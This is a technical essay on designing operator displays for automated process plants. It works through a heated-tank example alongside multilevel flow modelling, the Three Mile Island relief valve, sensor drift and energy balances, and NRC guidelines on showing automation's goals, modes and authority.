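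*Reasoning about Cause-effect through Control Functions in Multilevel Flow Modelling* (Zhang and Lind, 2017) marks this difference with separate symbols for wanted states, called targets, and unwanted states, called threats. Regulation to a target fails if the value is too high or too low, but a threat lies on one side only, so the analyst must specify which. In the heated tank, the temperature can miss its 40 °C target in either direction, whereas boiling is a threat only from above.

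### The tank's two loops

Suppose the heated tank has a level controller as well as a thermostat. The level controller adjusts the supply valve to keep 1,000 kg of water in the tank. In MFM, an actuation relation connects each control function to the flow it changes. A maintain relation connects the flow structure to the objective and is labeled with the function whose state matters.

| Part of the model | Level loop | Temperature loop |
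|---|---|---|
| Source | Cold water main | Electricity supply |
| Transport in | Flow through the supply valve | Heat from the heater |
| Storage | Water in the tank | Energy in the tank |
| Transport out | Flow to the mixing valve | Energy in the delivered water |
| Sink | Users | Users |
| Control function | Regulate | Regulate |
| Actuation relation points to | Flow through the supply valve | Heat from the heater |
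| Plant objective | 1,000 kg of water | Tank at 40 °C |
| Label on the maintain relation | Water in the tank | Energy in the tank |
| Control objective | Quick recovery after a change in demand | Quick recovery after a change in demand |

The two structures are linked. Water carries the heat to the users, which MFM represents with a "mediate" relation from the water flow to the energy flow. Because the temperature also depends on the amount of water, the thermostat relies on the level controller. If the heating element must stay under water, an "enable" relation can run from the level objective to the heater. Lind uses this relation in the mill example to show that the wheel cannot transfer energy without lubrication.

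Lind distinguishes the performance of the process from that of the controller, so each loop has two objectives. If the thermostat's output sticks at 52.25 kW, the tank will stay at 40 °C for as long as demand stays the same. This satisfies the plant objective, but nothing is regulating the temperature, and the next change in demand will expose the fault.

The relations also deal with the circularity that arises when an analyst treats a controller as one more component. The thermostat acts on the heater, the heater adds to the stored energy, and the stored energy determines whether the thermostat's objective is satisfied. These steps still form a loop, but each is a different kind of relation, so none is a means-end link pointing the wrong way. The heater both adds heat and serves as the controller's actuator, but it appears as a single transport. Lind concludes from such examples that a means-end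 analysis of an automated plant cannot meaningfully separate process functions from control functions.

One controller can also act on another. In Lind's example, a pump circulates water between two heat exchangers. A flow controller varies the pump's power to keep the flow at its setpoint, and a temperature controller adjusts that setpoint. The temperature controller's actuation relation therefore points to the flow controller instead of to a flow. An optimizer that raises the thermostat's setpoint from 40 to 45 °C would have the same place in the diagram as the temperature controller. It would also need its own objective, but that objective, a low electricity bill, is not a state of any flow of water or energy.

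Lind leaves out the controller's algorithm, as a modeller can also do in the abstraction hierarchy, but he includes its purpose.

### Explaining an automatic action

Zhang and Lind wrote rules that let software predict what a control function will do. If a regulated storage is too full, a controller that acts on the inflow should decrease it, and one that acts on the outflow should increase it. The directions reverse when the storage is too low. Software can then follow the effects of the action through the rest of the plant.

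They tested the rules on a simulated pressurized water reactor, concentrating on the pressurizer, the vessel whose level misled the operators at Three Mile Island. The model had three control functions for pressure and two for water levels. In the scenario, the pressurizer's heaters were on full power, its cooling spray was off, and the pressure rose too high. The rules gave three possible responses: less heating, more spray or an open relief valve. Only the relief valve was available, because the heaters and spray were under manual control. Opening it let out steam, which lowered the pressure but also removed coolant from the reactor. The falling level then required more flow from the charging pump, which drew down a second tank. In the simulation, that tank's level did not fall far enough for its own controller to start a make-up system.

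This chain is useful because it crosses several loops, each of which responds only to its own variable. Without it, an operator who saw the charging pump speed up might look for a leak. However, the rules also proposed the two responses that manual control had ruled out. Comparing proposals with actual valve and pump settings would remove such errors, but Zhang and Lind leave this comparison and an operator interface to future work. The case study therefore shows that the software can generate an explanation, but not that the explanation would help operators understand the plant better.

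The rules cover only PI and PID controllers, which are common in industry. Both respond to the error between a measurement and its setpoint and to the accumulated error, and PID controllers also respond to how fast the error is changing. The heated tank shows why an optimizer is harder to cover. At 43 °C, the heater is running at 72.25 kW. If the objective in the model is 40 °C, the stored energy is too high and the rule predicts less heating, so the heater appears faulty. If the objective is 45 °C, the rule predicts more heating and the heater appears to be working properly. Software can read the current objective from the setpoint when the optimizer acts through a thermostat, but an optimizer that commands the heater directly may have no setpoint.

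Large plants have too many loops to show all of them in full. Heussen and Lind (2012), in *Understanding Control Function and Failure From a Process Perspective*, suggest "folding" a working loop. Folding removes the control function and its objective from the model and replaces the storage with a balance. This is reasonable for the level loop because the supply valve replaces whatever water leaves the tank. If the controller fails, the analyst restores the storage without its control function, and the model again shows that the tank can fill or empty.

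A tank that is preheating can't be folded this way, because the optimizer saves money by letting the stored energy change. Folding also depends on knowing whether a controller works, which Heussen and Lind say would need a separate monitoring function. They leave open whether MFM can represent failures inside the controller.

### From a functional model to a screen

Liu, Nakata and Furuta (2002), in *Display Design of Process Systems Based on Functional Modelling*, developed a method for turning a functional model into a display, since the model alone does not determine what the display should look like. They observed that most industrial displays copy piping and instrumentation diagrams, which do not always give operators what they need. Their alternative uses a set of standard functions, called functional primitives, and a library with a geometric figure for each one. Because the primitives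 are reusable, a designer does not have to invent new graphics for every plant. They demonstrated the method on a central heating system.

The same researchers later extended the method to automatic controllers, in work for the Tokyo Electric Power Company. It has five steps:

1. Model the controller's functions as a means-ends hierarchy.
2. Describe each function by a primitive, whose behaviour has a standard explanation.
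3. Use the model to identify the information that the operator needs to see.
4. Take a graphic for each primitive from the library.
5. Combine primitives into "functional macros" to limit clutter, and follow a set of principles to map the model to the display.

For the tank's thermostat, the primitives might be measuring the temperature, comparing it with the setpoint and limiting the command to what the heater can deliver. The display must show both temperatures for the comparison and the heater's maximum power for the limit. A macro could draw the group as one figure, so that the operator sees the gap between the two temperatures and whether the heater has power to spare.

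Their main case was the electrical and hydraulic controller of a nuclear power plant, which positions the turbine's steam valves. The controller has several modes, and the same valve movement can mean different things in each. In a simple experiment, their display appeared to help people identify the mode better than a conventional display that gave each sensor its own indicator. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The conventional display was a weak comparison because it left people to work out the mode from separate readings, and an operator who knows the mode may still not know whether it is right for the situation.

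Like a separate hierarchy for the controller, this method only works if designers can list the controller's internal functions, and a trained network may not have any they can list. A display can read the turbine controller's mode because the mode is part of the controller's design, but a "preheating" label on the tank's learned optimizer would only describe a pattern in its behaviour.

Lind's notation requires less. The wiring shows that the optimizer acts on the heater, so an analyst can draw the actuation relation without looking inside the network. Choosing the control function and objective is harder. *Foundations for Functional Modeling of Technical Artefacts* (Lind, 2024) relates a system's structure and dispositions to its functions and goals. Engineers can study a network's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do under given conditions, by running it on a simulated tank. But if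 the network switches off the heater at 60 °C, the test does not show whether it did so to avoid danger or only because further heating was not worth the money.

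## Separating plant state, controller estimate and command

In multilevel flow modeling, a single actuation relation joins the tank's thermostat to the heat it controls. In the plant, that connection runs through a thermometer, a calculation, a cable and a heating element, and any of them can fail while the others keep working. An operator has to look at these parts separately to find out why the water is warming.

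### Three parties and six signals

Greg Jamieson and Kim Vicente argue for this kind of separation in *Designing Effective Human-Automation-Plant Interfaces* (2005). They treat the human, the automation and the plant as three elements, and use control theory to draw distinctions that they think automation research and design should respect. They show how automation interfaces in some nuclear plants do not reflect these distinctions, and they also apply the framework to automation modes. After evaluating published design guidelines, they conclude that the guidelines often omit what the framework reveals, and they propose their own. They expect the approach to give designers more concrete criteria, which is a claim about design work rather than operator performance.

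Krebsbach and Musliner (2003) are more pessimistic about the same three parties. In *Plant + Control System + Human*, they argue from anecdotal evidence that current approaches to supervisory control are inherently insufficient because they combine human flaws with sophisticated but brittle automation. In their review *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expect new reactors to be highly automated and their operators to need new kinds of information, which suggests that the problem will persist.

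Control engineers use separate symbols for quantities that a display can easily merge. For the tank's temperature loop, three equations are enough:

y = T + b

u = K₁(r − T̂) + K₂ ∫(r − T̂) dt

dE/dt = Q − D

The first equation describes the thermometer, whose reading y is the true temperature T plus an error b. The second describes the thermostat, which compares the setpoint r with its own estimate of the temperature, T̂, and calculates a command u using the tuning constants K₁ and K₂. The third is the tank's energy balance, where Q is the power the heater actually supplies and D is the heat that leaves with the delivered water.

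When everything works, b is zero, T̂ equals T and Q equals u, so a display can show one temperature and one power without misleading anyone. A fault makes T̂ differ from T or Q differ from u. The integral in the second equation keeps changing the command until the estimate equals the setpoint. The loop therefore holds the estimate at 40 °C, but it holds the water at 40 °C only if the estimate is right.

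| Signal | On the heated tank | What the operator can't tell if it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 40 °C, or 45 °C when preheating | Whether a rise in temperature follows an instruction |
| Measurement | Thermometer reading | What information the controller is receiving |
| Controller's estimate | Temperature used in the calculation | Whether the controller has corrected or replaced the reading |
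| Command | Power the thermostat calls for | Whether a wrong power starts in the controller or the heater |
| Actuator position | Power the heater delivers | Whether the heater has followed the command |
| Disturbance | Demand, supply temperature | Whether the controller is compensating for a change elsewhere |

In a simple thermostat, the estimate is the latest reading, but a predictive controller may have several estimates of the same variable. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of lecture slides, includes a screen from a refinery's predictive controller, which may handle 20 to 30 variables. For the temperature of one bed of material, the screen lists a measured value of 579.3, a predicted value of 579.36, a future value of 579.38, a steady-state value of 581.36 and an "unbiased model" value of 379.35. Predictive controllers commonly correct their models by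 the gap between prediction and measurement, but an operator would need to know this controller well to judge whether a gap of 200 matters. The screen keeps the signals separate, as it should, but doesn't show how they are related, so the operator has to work that out.

A hidden disturbance can make a correctly working controller look faulty. If the cold supply drops from 15 to 10 °C, holding the tank at 40 °C takes 62.7 kW instead of 52.25 kW. An operator who can see the supply temperature will recognize the extra 10.45 kW as a normal response. If the display's calculations still use 15 °C, the same 10.45 kW looks like an unexplained heat loss from the tank.

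The mode determines which signals are connected. In automatic mode, the thermostat calculates the command from the setpoint. In manual mode, the operator chooses the command, and the setpoint has no effect even if the panel still shows 40 °C. If demand falls while the heater is in manual at 52.25 kW, the water warms and the thermostat will not stop it at 40 °C. A display could dim the setpoint in manual mode to show that it is out of use.

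### The valve at Three Mile Island

The best-known case of confusing a command with an actuator position happened at Three Mile Island. A relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened as designed when the pressure rose, and should have closed when the pressure dropped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the valve had failed to close, which left an opening in the reactor's cooling system. The Commission explained that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal to close had been sent.

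The operators thought the valve was closed. They already believed the pressurizer held plenty of water, so the light gave them no reason to look for a leak. Coolant kept escaping until they closed another valve downstream, about two hours and twenty-two minutes later, according to btw.media.

Eight days after the accident, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed the valve's failure to close among six potential human, design and mechanical failures. In a later summary, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) included the missing position indicator among the root causes and commented that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy".

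The control room had other evidence. btw.media lists falling coolant pressure, unusually hot drain piping, rising radiation in the containment building and a filling sump. These signs were all consistent with an open valve, but the operators had to make the connection themselves, under stress and with training that the commission judged deficient. MIT OpenCourseWare attributes their failure partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports an existing belief and discount the rest.

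A position sensor on the valve would have directly contradicted the light. A coolant mass balance could have exposed the loss even if that sensor had failed, but it would have required knowing how much water was in the reactor, and no instrument showed the coolant level there.

The heated tank's panel can mislead in the same way. Suppose part of the heating element burns out, so the heater delivers only 72% of the power the thermostat commands. The thermostat raises its command to 72.25 kW, so the water receives 52.25 kW and stays at 40 °C. If the panel labels the command "heater power", it shows 72.25 kW, the same figure as during deliberate preheating. The operator needs a power meter on the heater to see that it is delivering 20 kW less than the panel shows.

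### A leak behind a steady level

A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the tank springs a leak of 0.05 kg/s while users are drawing 0.50 kg/s. Without a level controller, the tank would lose 180 kg of water an hour, and the operator would see the level fall. With one, the level dips slightly, the controller opens the supply valve further, and the inflow rises from 0.50 to 0.55 kg/s. The level then returns to its setpoint, although the tank is still leaking 180 kg an hour.

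A trend display of the level shows a flat line. The valve command has risen, but that has several possible explanations:

- If the measured inflow is still 0.50 kg/s, the valve has opened further to make up for low pressure in the main or a partial blockage.
- If the inflow and the delivered flow are both 0.55 kg/s, users are drawing more water.
- If the inflow is 0.55 kg/s and the delivered flow is 0.50 kg/s, with a steady level, water is escaping.

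The operator therefore needs separate readings for the command, the actual inflow and the delivered flow. On an ecological display, the mass funnel leans as though the tank were filling at 0.05 kg/s, yet the mark for the stored water does not move. This discrepancy would be easier to notice if the display showed it as a separate quantity. The experimental interface in *The Effect of Visual Attention Dispersion on Cognitive Response Time* does something similar for cooling water, using gauges and bar charts to show the supply, the demand and the difference between them.

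The energy balance helps locate the leak. Each kilogram that escapes from the tank takes 104.5 kJ with it, so a leak of 0.05 kg/s there means the heater has to supply another 5.2 kW to warm the replacement water. If the same leak is in the cold pipe between the flow meter and the tank, the heater stays at 52.25 kW. An operator with both the mass and energy balances would know whether to inspect the pipe or the tank.

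The level controller can conceal the leak only until its valve is fully open. If the valve can pass at most 0.70 kg/s, the level holds steady until demand reaches 0.65 kg/s. If demand rises to 0.68 kg/s, the tank starts to lose 0.03 kg/s. Because the level begins to fall just after demand changes, the operator may well blame demand and overlook a leak that is several days old. The refinery slides include a redesigned display with a symbol for a variable that has "wound up", meaning that its valve is fully open or closed. On the tank, that symbol would show why the level was falling, but it would appear too late to catch the leak early.

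Automating level control has removed the task of adjusting the valve, but someone still has to find the leak. Bainbridge (1983) makes the general point by quoting Bibby and colleagues, who observed that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust and maintain them.

### A thermometer that drifts

A faulty sensor is harder to spot than a leak, because the controller and the display may both rely on it. Suppose the tank's thermometer starts to read low, and its error grows steadily to 5 °C over 17.4 minutes. The thermostat responds to the slightest drop in the reading by adding just enough heat to keep it at 40 °C. The real temperature rises to 45 °C, which takes the same 20.9 MJ as preheating, so the heater runs at 72.25 kW.

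The controller is working properly on false information. The setpoint is 40 °C, the reading is 40 °C and the heater power equals the command. Users notice nothing, and the loop would look normal to an operator who looks only at the temperature.

However, the energy balance does not close. The heater supplies 72.25 kW and the delivered water removes 52.25 kW, so the stored energy should be rising at 20 kW. The display calculates stored energy from the thermometer reading, which is constant, so it shows no rise. In deliberate preheating, the reading climbs and accounts for the 20 kW. The two cases can therefore be distinguished on the display, but not from the heater's power alone.

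Several other events also make the panel show 72.25 kW. The table compares these events while they are in progress, assuming that the thermostat acts on the heater and that every sensor except the drifting thermometer is accurate.

| Event | Setpoint | Temperature reading | Command | Heater power | Balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preheating | Raised towards 45 °C | Rising | 72.25 kW | 72.25 kW | Both close |
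| Heater stuck on | 40 °C | Rising | Falls to zero | 72.25 kW | Both close |
| Part of the element burnt out | 40 °C | Steady | 72.25 kW | 52.25 kW | Both close |
| Demand of 0.69 kg/s | 40 °C | Steady | 72.25 kW | 72.25 kW | Both close |
| Tank leak of 0.19 kg/s | 40 °C | Steady | 72.25 kW | 72.25 kW | 0.19 kg/s and 20 kW missing |
| Thermometer drifting low | 40 °C | Steady | 72.25 kW | 72.25 kW | 20 kW missing, no water missing |

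The first row shows that the heater is following an instruction. Whether the instruction was sensible depends on the optimizer's purpose, which none of these signals includes.

The table also depends on accurate sensors at the outlet. If the delivered-flow meter reads 0.50 kg/s when users are drawing 0.69 kg/s, the display looks the same as it would for the leak. Someone would have to inspect the floor for water to tell the two apart.

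The energy funnel shows the fault only while the thermometer is drifting. When the drift stops, the thermometer's error stays at 5 °C but the tank stops warming. The heater returns to 52.25 kW and the energy balance closes again, with the water at 45 °C and the display still showing 40 °C. An operator who was busy during those 17.4 minutes would see nothing wrong in the energy funnel afterwards. A safety cut-out set to 60 °C on the same thermometer would now switch off the heater only when the water reached 65 °C.

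A running total of the missing energy would still show 20.9 MJ unaccounted for, but it would also accumulate small errors. If the power meter reads 1% high, it adds a false 20.9 MJ to the total in about 11 hours. A very slow drift is hard to catch by either method. If the same 5 °C error develops over a whole day, only 0.24 kW is unaccounted for at any moment, which is less than half a percent of the heater's normal power.

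The mixing valve offers a more lasting check, because it draws less water from a hotter tank. If it takes only 0.417 kg/s from the tank to deliver 0.5 kg/s at 40 °C, the tank temperature must be

15 + (0.5 × 25)/0.417 = 45 °C.

This result does not use the tank thermometer, and it stays correct after the drift ends.

Software can do the same kind of calculation continuously. *Monitoring and Control Interface Based on Virtual Sensors* describes an interface for a heat exchanger that estimates outlet temperatures, either from a model of the exchanger or from observers, algorithms that reconstruct one variable from measurements of others. By comparing the estimates with sensor readings, the interface can detect and identify a failed sensor and keep controlling the temperature. This is another reason to show the estimate and the measurement separately, because the operator should know when the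 controller has switched from a measured temperature to a calculated one.

### What the balances need from the sensors

The cross-check on the thermometer works only if the plant measures the delivered flow and its temperature independently. Without those sensors, a designer could calculate the delivered heat as the heater power minus the rise in stored energy, but the energy balance would then always close, even if the thermometer were wrong. In the drift case, the calculation gives 72.25 − 0 = 72.25 kW, and the display would show a balanced tank with an unusually high demand.

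Omitting a sensor also hides the leak. If the software calculates the delivered flow as the inflow minus the rise in stored water, it reports 0.55 kg/s and no discrepancy. In both cases, the graphics look just as they would with a full set of sensors.

Vicente and Rasmussen encourage designers to combine readings. They criticize "rote instruments", which give each sensor its own indicator, and propose "smart instruments" that show the properties relevant to the operator's goals, much as human perception does. Combining readings is useful, but one bad reading can then affect several graphics at once. The tank's thermometer supplies both the temperature scale and the mark for stored energy. If it drifts, the two still agree, and an operator could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

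In *Work Domain Analysis of a Pasteurization Plant*, Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson used abstraction hierarchies to examine how unreliable or faulty sensors affect the information that reaches the operator. Reising then extended the hierarchy in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (1999) to indicate which instruments a display requires. On the tank, the two control loops need only a level sensor and a thermometer. The two balances also need the supply flow, the supply temperature, the heater power, the delivered flow and the delivered temperature. An ecological display can therefore need more than three times as many sensors as the controllers do.

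Reising also tested people on a simulated pasteurization plant, using either an ecological display or a conventional "mimic" display, which puts digital readings on a diagram of the equipment. Sensor failures did not appear to harm steady-state control with either display. Higher-order information, such as balances, appeared to help diagnosis when it came from dedicated sensors, but diagnosis suffered when the software derived it from measurements taken further away. Even then, the ecological display helped people detect faults and reason about them in general terms better than the mimic display did, although their diagnoses were less accurate. On average, neither display was better. In a 2004 paper on the same problem, Reising and Sanderson reported that failure diagnosis was best with an ecological display and fuller instrumentation.

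Because of this loss of accuracy, an operator who notices 20 kW missing may diagnose a heater fault, replace the heater and leave the bad thermometer in place. Designers therefore have good reason to treat sensors as part of the display's design, instead of accepting whichever ones the control loops already use.

Random noise seems to do less damage. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually increased the noise in some sensors of DURESS III, a later version of the simulated process. At every noise level, people with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than those with another display. But noise scatters readings around the true value, so a person can average it out by eye. A drifting thermometer's readings move steadily away from the true value, and the controller changes the plant's state in response. The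 experiment therefore provides little evidence about drift.

A second thermometer is the obvious remedy for drift, but if one reads 40 °C and the other 45 °C, the operator knows only that at least one is wrong. People may also stay with the instrument they know. Youmans and Ohlsson (2005) studied this with a simulated machine interface and state their result in the title, *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*. Showing both readings on the same temperature scale would help, together with the 45 °C calculated from the mixing valve's flows and marked as a calculation. The operator could then see which thermometer agrees with the calculated temperature.

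## Showing the controller's goals and authority

With good sensors, an operator can tell that the tank's heater is following an instruction to preheat the water to 45 °C. The operator cannot tell from the readings what the instruction is for or whether the optimizer was authorized to give it. Designers have to add the instruction's purpose and the optimizer's authority to an ecological display.

### Goals on the means-end structure

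In 2004, Furukawa, Nakatani and Inagaki proposed what they called an intention-represented ecological interface. It adds marks to the means-end structure of a standard ecological display to show which goals an automatic controller is serving, by what means, and how these contribute to the whole system's top goal.

A controller's intent is the outcome its actions are meant to achieve. When the optimizer preheats the tank, the extra stored heat is a means to the intended outcome, a lower electricity bill. Preheating also makes the mixing valve draw less water from the tank, but a display that marked this side effect as a goal would mislead the operator.

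The marks are most useful when the same action can serve different goals. The heater might run at 72.25 kW because the price of electricity is about to rise, or because users are drawing more water.

| What the display would mark | Preheating | Demand of 0.69 kg/s |
|---|---|---|
| Means in use | Heater at 72.25 kW | Heater at 72.25 kW |
| Immediate goal | Raise the stored energy from 104.5 to 125.4 MJ | Keep the stored energy at 104.5 MJ |
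| Higher goal | Buy less electricity after the price rise, and still deliver water at 40 °C | Deliver water at 40 °C now |
| What to expect next | Power drops to 52.25 kW when the tank reaches 45 °C | Power stays at 72.25 kW until demand falls |

When demand is high, the display would highlight the plant's usual route from the heater up to the delivery of water at 40 °C. For the extra 20 kW during preheating, the designer has to add a second route to the hierarchy, through storage to a low electricity bill. Adding this route is easy enough when the objective involves a single price, but harder when it combines several terms.

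An operator can test a displayed goal against what happens next. At 43 °C, the tank needs another 8.36 MJ to reach 45 °C, which takes about 7 minutes at 20 kW. If the power has not dropped by then, the operator has a reason to investigate. The operator would notice a stuck heater sooner, because its power would not match the command.

A display can show a controller's goal correctly even when the controller is acting on wrong information. If an optimizer's clock is wrong, it is still heating the tank to reduce the bill, so the marks alone would not reveal the error.

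The marks also have to be based on data from the controller while it runs. If a designer types "save money" under the optimizer when drawing the display, that label will stay the same whatever the optimizer does. The display can read a predictive controller's plan, and it can read the setpoint that any optimizer working through a thermostat has to send. A learned optimizer that commands the heater directly may not provide a plan or a setpoint.

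Furukawa, Nakatani and Inagaki tested their interface on a simulated process with partial automation. People performed significantly better with it than with a standard ecological display. The researchers concluded that the interface can help operators assess what automatic controllers are doing, recognize the controllers' goals and predict their actions. They also expected it to help operators plan their own actions and reason about unfamiliar situations.

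Both displays were ecological, so the advantage probably came from the information about intent rather than from the ecological graphics. However, the result does not show that goals have to appear on a means-end structure, because a line of text giving the controller's target and the reason for it might have helped as much. It is also unclear which of the listed abilities improved, since someone who had only become better at predicting the next control action would have performed better too.

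In *Supporting System-Centered View of Operators Through Ecological Interface Design* (2003), Furukawa and Parasuraman noted that there was little empirical evidence that ecological displays help people work with automation. They reported two experiments from different domains, one of them flight simulation.

### What a regulator expects to see

Human factors researchers call the general principle automation transparency. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes it as making the responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities or effects of automation directly observable, and reports a test of it in a nuclear plant simulator.

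NRC staff look for much the same things when they review the control rooms of nuclear power plants. Their current reference is the fourth revision of *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026). It lists updates to several sections but not to the one on automation, so the detailed criteria in the third revision (NRC, 2020) should still apply, apart from changes of wording.

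Under the criteria, a display should show the automation's current goals, the process it is using to achieve them, its inputs and the quality of those inputs. The NRC gives the example of a controller for the water level in a steam generator. If the display shows that the controller is set to keep the level within a certain range, an operator who sees the level outside that range can tell that there may be a problem. The example fits a thermostat well, but an optimizer changes the range itself, so the operator also needs to know why it changed.

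Displays should show progress as well, for instance with a trend graph that includes the goal. For the tank, the graph would show the temperature climbing towards a line at 45 °C, with the expected price rise marked on the time axis. Operators should also be able to ask why the controller is taking an action, and get a brief explanation first and more detail on request. The tank's operator might first see that the optimizer is preheating before a price rise, and then open the price forecast and the planned heater power.

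Another criterion is that the display should show how reliable the automation is now, if its reliability varies with conditions. The NRC suggests green for the conditions the automation was designed for, yellow when conditions depart from them, and red when operators can no longer rely on it. A designer who tuned the tank's optimizer for demands between 0.3 and 0.7 kg/s could turn the symbol yellow at 0.8 kg/s, but would need test results to know where red should begin.

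These criteria specify what operators should be able to find out, but mostly not how the display should present it. For example, either a text field or a marked hierarchy would meet the criterion on goals. The criteria are not legal requirements, so a reviewer may also accept a design that departs from them.

The automation criteria are this general partly because of the research behind them. In *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, the conference paper that presents the groundwork for the criteria, O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) acknowledge that display design for automation had been studied much less than topics such as trust. The existing work dealt with very general characteristics of displays. Many of the studies they reviewed had students doing fairly simple tasks on desktop computers, which is rather different from a trained crew working in a control room.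 They also consider how to measure reliability an unsolved problem, especially for automation that diagnoses faults or plans responses.

### Labelling who does what

A controller's authority consists of the functions it may act on, the limits on its actions, and the people who can override it. The simplest way to show which functions it may act on is to label each function in the hierarchy with the name of who or what may act on it.

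In *An Empirical Study on Ecological Interface Design for Multiple Robot Operations* (2008), Furukawa did this for a team of robots in RoboFlag, a simulation based on real robots. One player directs a team that tries to take a flag from the opponents' territory and bring it home while defending its own flag. A robot stops working if an opponent hits it in enemy territory.

Players can send a robot to points they choose or switch it to one of two automatic modes. In "Rush and Back", it heads straight for the flag and returns home after capturing it. In "Stop or Guard", it waits until an opponent comes within range and then tries to hit that opponent. The robots also adjust their course slightly on their own to avoid opponents and obstacles.

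Furukawa's hierarchy for defence divides "intercept opponents" into two functions. He labels blocking opponents "by operator / auto", because a robot can do it in its guarding mode or under manual control. He labels cooperation between the defensive robots "by operator". The labels show which part of the defence is not automated. Each robot can guard the area around it, but the player has to space the robots out so that together they cover the approach to the flag.

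An operator may not notice this in a list of automatic modes. For the heated tank, a similar label would show that the level controller can adjust the supply valve but only a person can shut off the cold water main, which may be necessary if there is a leak.

A label such as "by operator / auto" lists what can control a function but doesn't show what currently controls it. The tank's operator needs to know whether the heater is in manual or automatic mode. A display could put both names beside the heater and highlight the active one. When there are several controllers, it should also show which one is acting, since the thermostat may be setting the heater's power while the optimizer sets the thermostat's target.

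### Capturing flags

Furukawa used the hierarchy to design additions to the game's display. One addition, the "field of play", shows the path from a robot to the flag and the area from which opponents could reach a robot on that path. Another shows a fan-shaped sector in which a guarding robot has a good chance of intercepting an opponent. Gaps between the sectors show where the defence is weak.

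In the first experiment, 22 students played against a fully automatic team. Eleven used the original display and eleven used the new one. They practised until they had settled on a strategy and then played five games each. Students with the new display captured an average of 1.20 flags per game, compared with 0.75 for students with the original display (p = 0.022). Students with the new display also won 63.6% of their games, compared with 45.4% for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.184).

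Furukawa found no significant difference in flags captured by opponents, hits on either team's robots, game length or the time to either side's first capture. Performance was significantly better with the new display on one of the eight measures. If the display had no effect and the measures were independent, at least one of the eight would reach p = 0.022 by chance about 16% of the time. Measures from the same game are related, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it is a reason to treat the improvement in captures as provisional.

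The players' accounts of what they used are more informative about automation. Five players handed over the steering, relying mainly on Rush and Back to capture the flag, and four of them used the field of play to follow the robots and the situation around their course. The six who steered by hand had fixed their routes and timing in advance, and none of them used the field of play during the games, although they said it had helped them develop their strategies in training. With so few players, this difference could be a coincidence, but it fits the case for showing an automatic controller's intended course to the person supervising it.

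For the second experiment, Furukawa wanted a wider range of strategies. He gave the opponents a fourth defender and randomly varied the route and timing of their attacks, so players could no longer depend on a fixed defence. He also added bars to the robots to show their direction and speed. Three groups of seven people played two rounds each. One group used the new display first and the original second, another used them in the opposite order, and the last group used the original both times.

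Performance did not differ significantly in any comparison, so the second experiment did not reproduce the advantage found in the first. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because with groups of seven, only a very large effect was likely to show.

Players again used the added graphics when their strategies called for them. All three who repositioned their defenders during play used the defensive sectors, as did one of the eleven who had chosen fixed positions in training. Some players who chose routes as they went said they had practised enough to judge the situation without the graphics. All fourteen who tried the new display steered their attacks by hand, so the experiment provides no evidence about supervising an automatic attack.

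When Furukawa asked what was missing, the players reported no lack of information about functions, but three said it might be useful to know a robot's intent, for example that it was about to turn because an opponent was in front of it. The new display showed where robots were heading and how well they covered the ground, but not why one was about to change course. Furukawa planned to add intent at the next stage.

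Experiments with robot games are weak evidence about displays for plants. A player who makes a mistake loses only a game, and can learn everything the automatic modes do within an hour or so. Neither experiment set out to test whether players could recognize a fault in the automation, but an operator whose tank is at 43 °C and rising has to allow for one. That operator may also be supervising an optimizer with far more possible behaviours than Rush and Back. The experiments do show that a designer can build a hierarchy that labels the operator's and the automation's functions, and derive graphics from it that at least some people choose to use.

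### Limits, modes and overrides

A name beside a function does not show what the controller may do without approval. The NRC distinguishes five levels of automation, which differ in how people and automation divide the work and the decisions. Any level except the first could apply to choosing the tank's target temperature. The first level has no automatic control that could use a target.

| Level | On the heated tank |
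|---|---|
| Manual operation | The operator sets the heater's power directly |
| Shared operation | The operator chooses the target and the thermostat sets the power |
| Operation by consent | The optimizer proposes each new target and waits for approval |
| Operation by exception | The optimizer changes the target itself, but needs approval above 42 °C |
| Autonomous operation | The optimizer chooses any target up to 45 °C, and the operator monitors it |

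Under operation by exception, the NRC expects the display to identify what the automation has encountered, which options the operator has and what each would involve. The optimizer should request approval when it plans to heat the tank to 45 °C. If it waits until the water reaches 42 °C, about 7 minutes will have passed and the operator will have less time to decide. The display should also show what happens if nobody responds. If the optimizer then holds the tank at 42 °C, it will have stored 8.36 MJ of extra heat instead of the planned 20.9 MJ, which reduces the saving but does no harm.

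The temperature scale is a natural place to mark these limits: 42 °C for approval, 45 °C for the optimizer's maximum and 60 °C for the safety cut-out. Each mark needs its own symbol, because an operator can approve a target above 42 °C but should not be able to approve one above 60 °C.

It also matters which equipment enforces a limit. If the optimizer's software contains the 45 °C maximum, a fault in that software could produce a setpoint of 55 °C while the display still shows 45 °C as the limit. If the thermostat instead rejected any setpoint above 45 °C from the optimizer, the displayed limit would hold even if the optimizer failed.

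Modes are distinct from levels because a system can change how it does its work without changing the division of responsibility. The tank's optimizer might operate by exception in two modes, one that preheats before a price rise and another that preheats before a peak in demand too large for the heater to meet alone. If the operator mistakes the demand mode for the price mode and cancels the preheating because the tariff has changed, users may run short of hot water during the peak. The NRC wants the current mode to be conspicuous for this reason.

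Automatic mode changes need more care, because the operator didn't ask for them. The NRC's criteria call for a notice before the change and another when it happens, with enough time between them for operators to adjust if their own tasks will change. The conditions that caused the change should also be easy to find. The on-screen controls section of the 2020 edition adds that operators should know the points at which a mode changes, the limits on actions and the circumstances in which they must take over. The 2026 revision made minor updates to that section.

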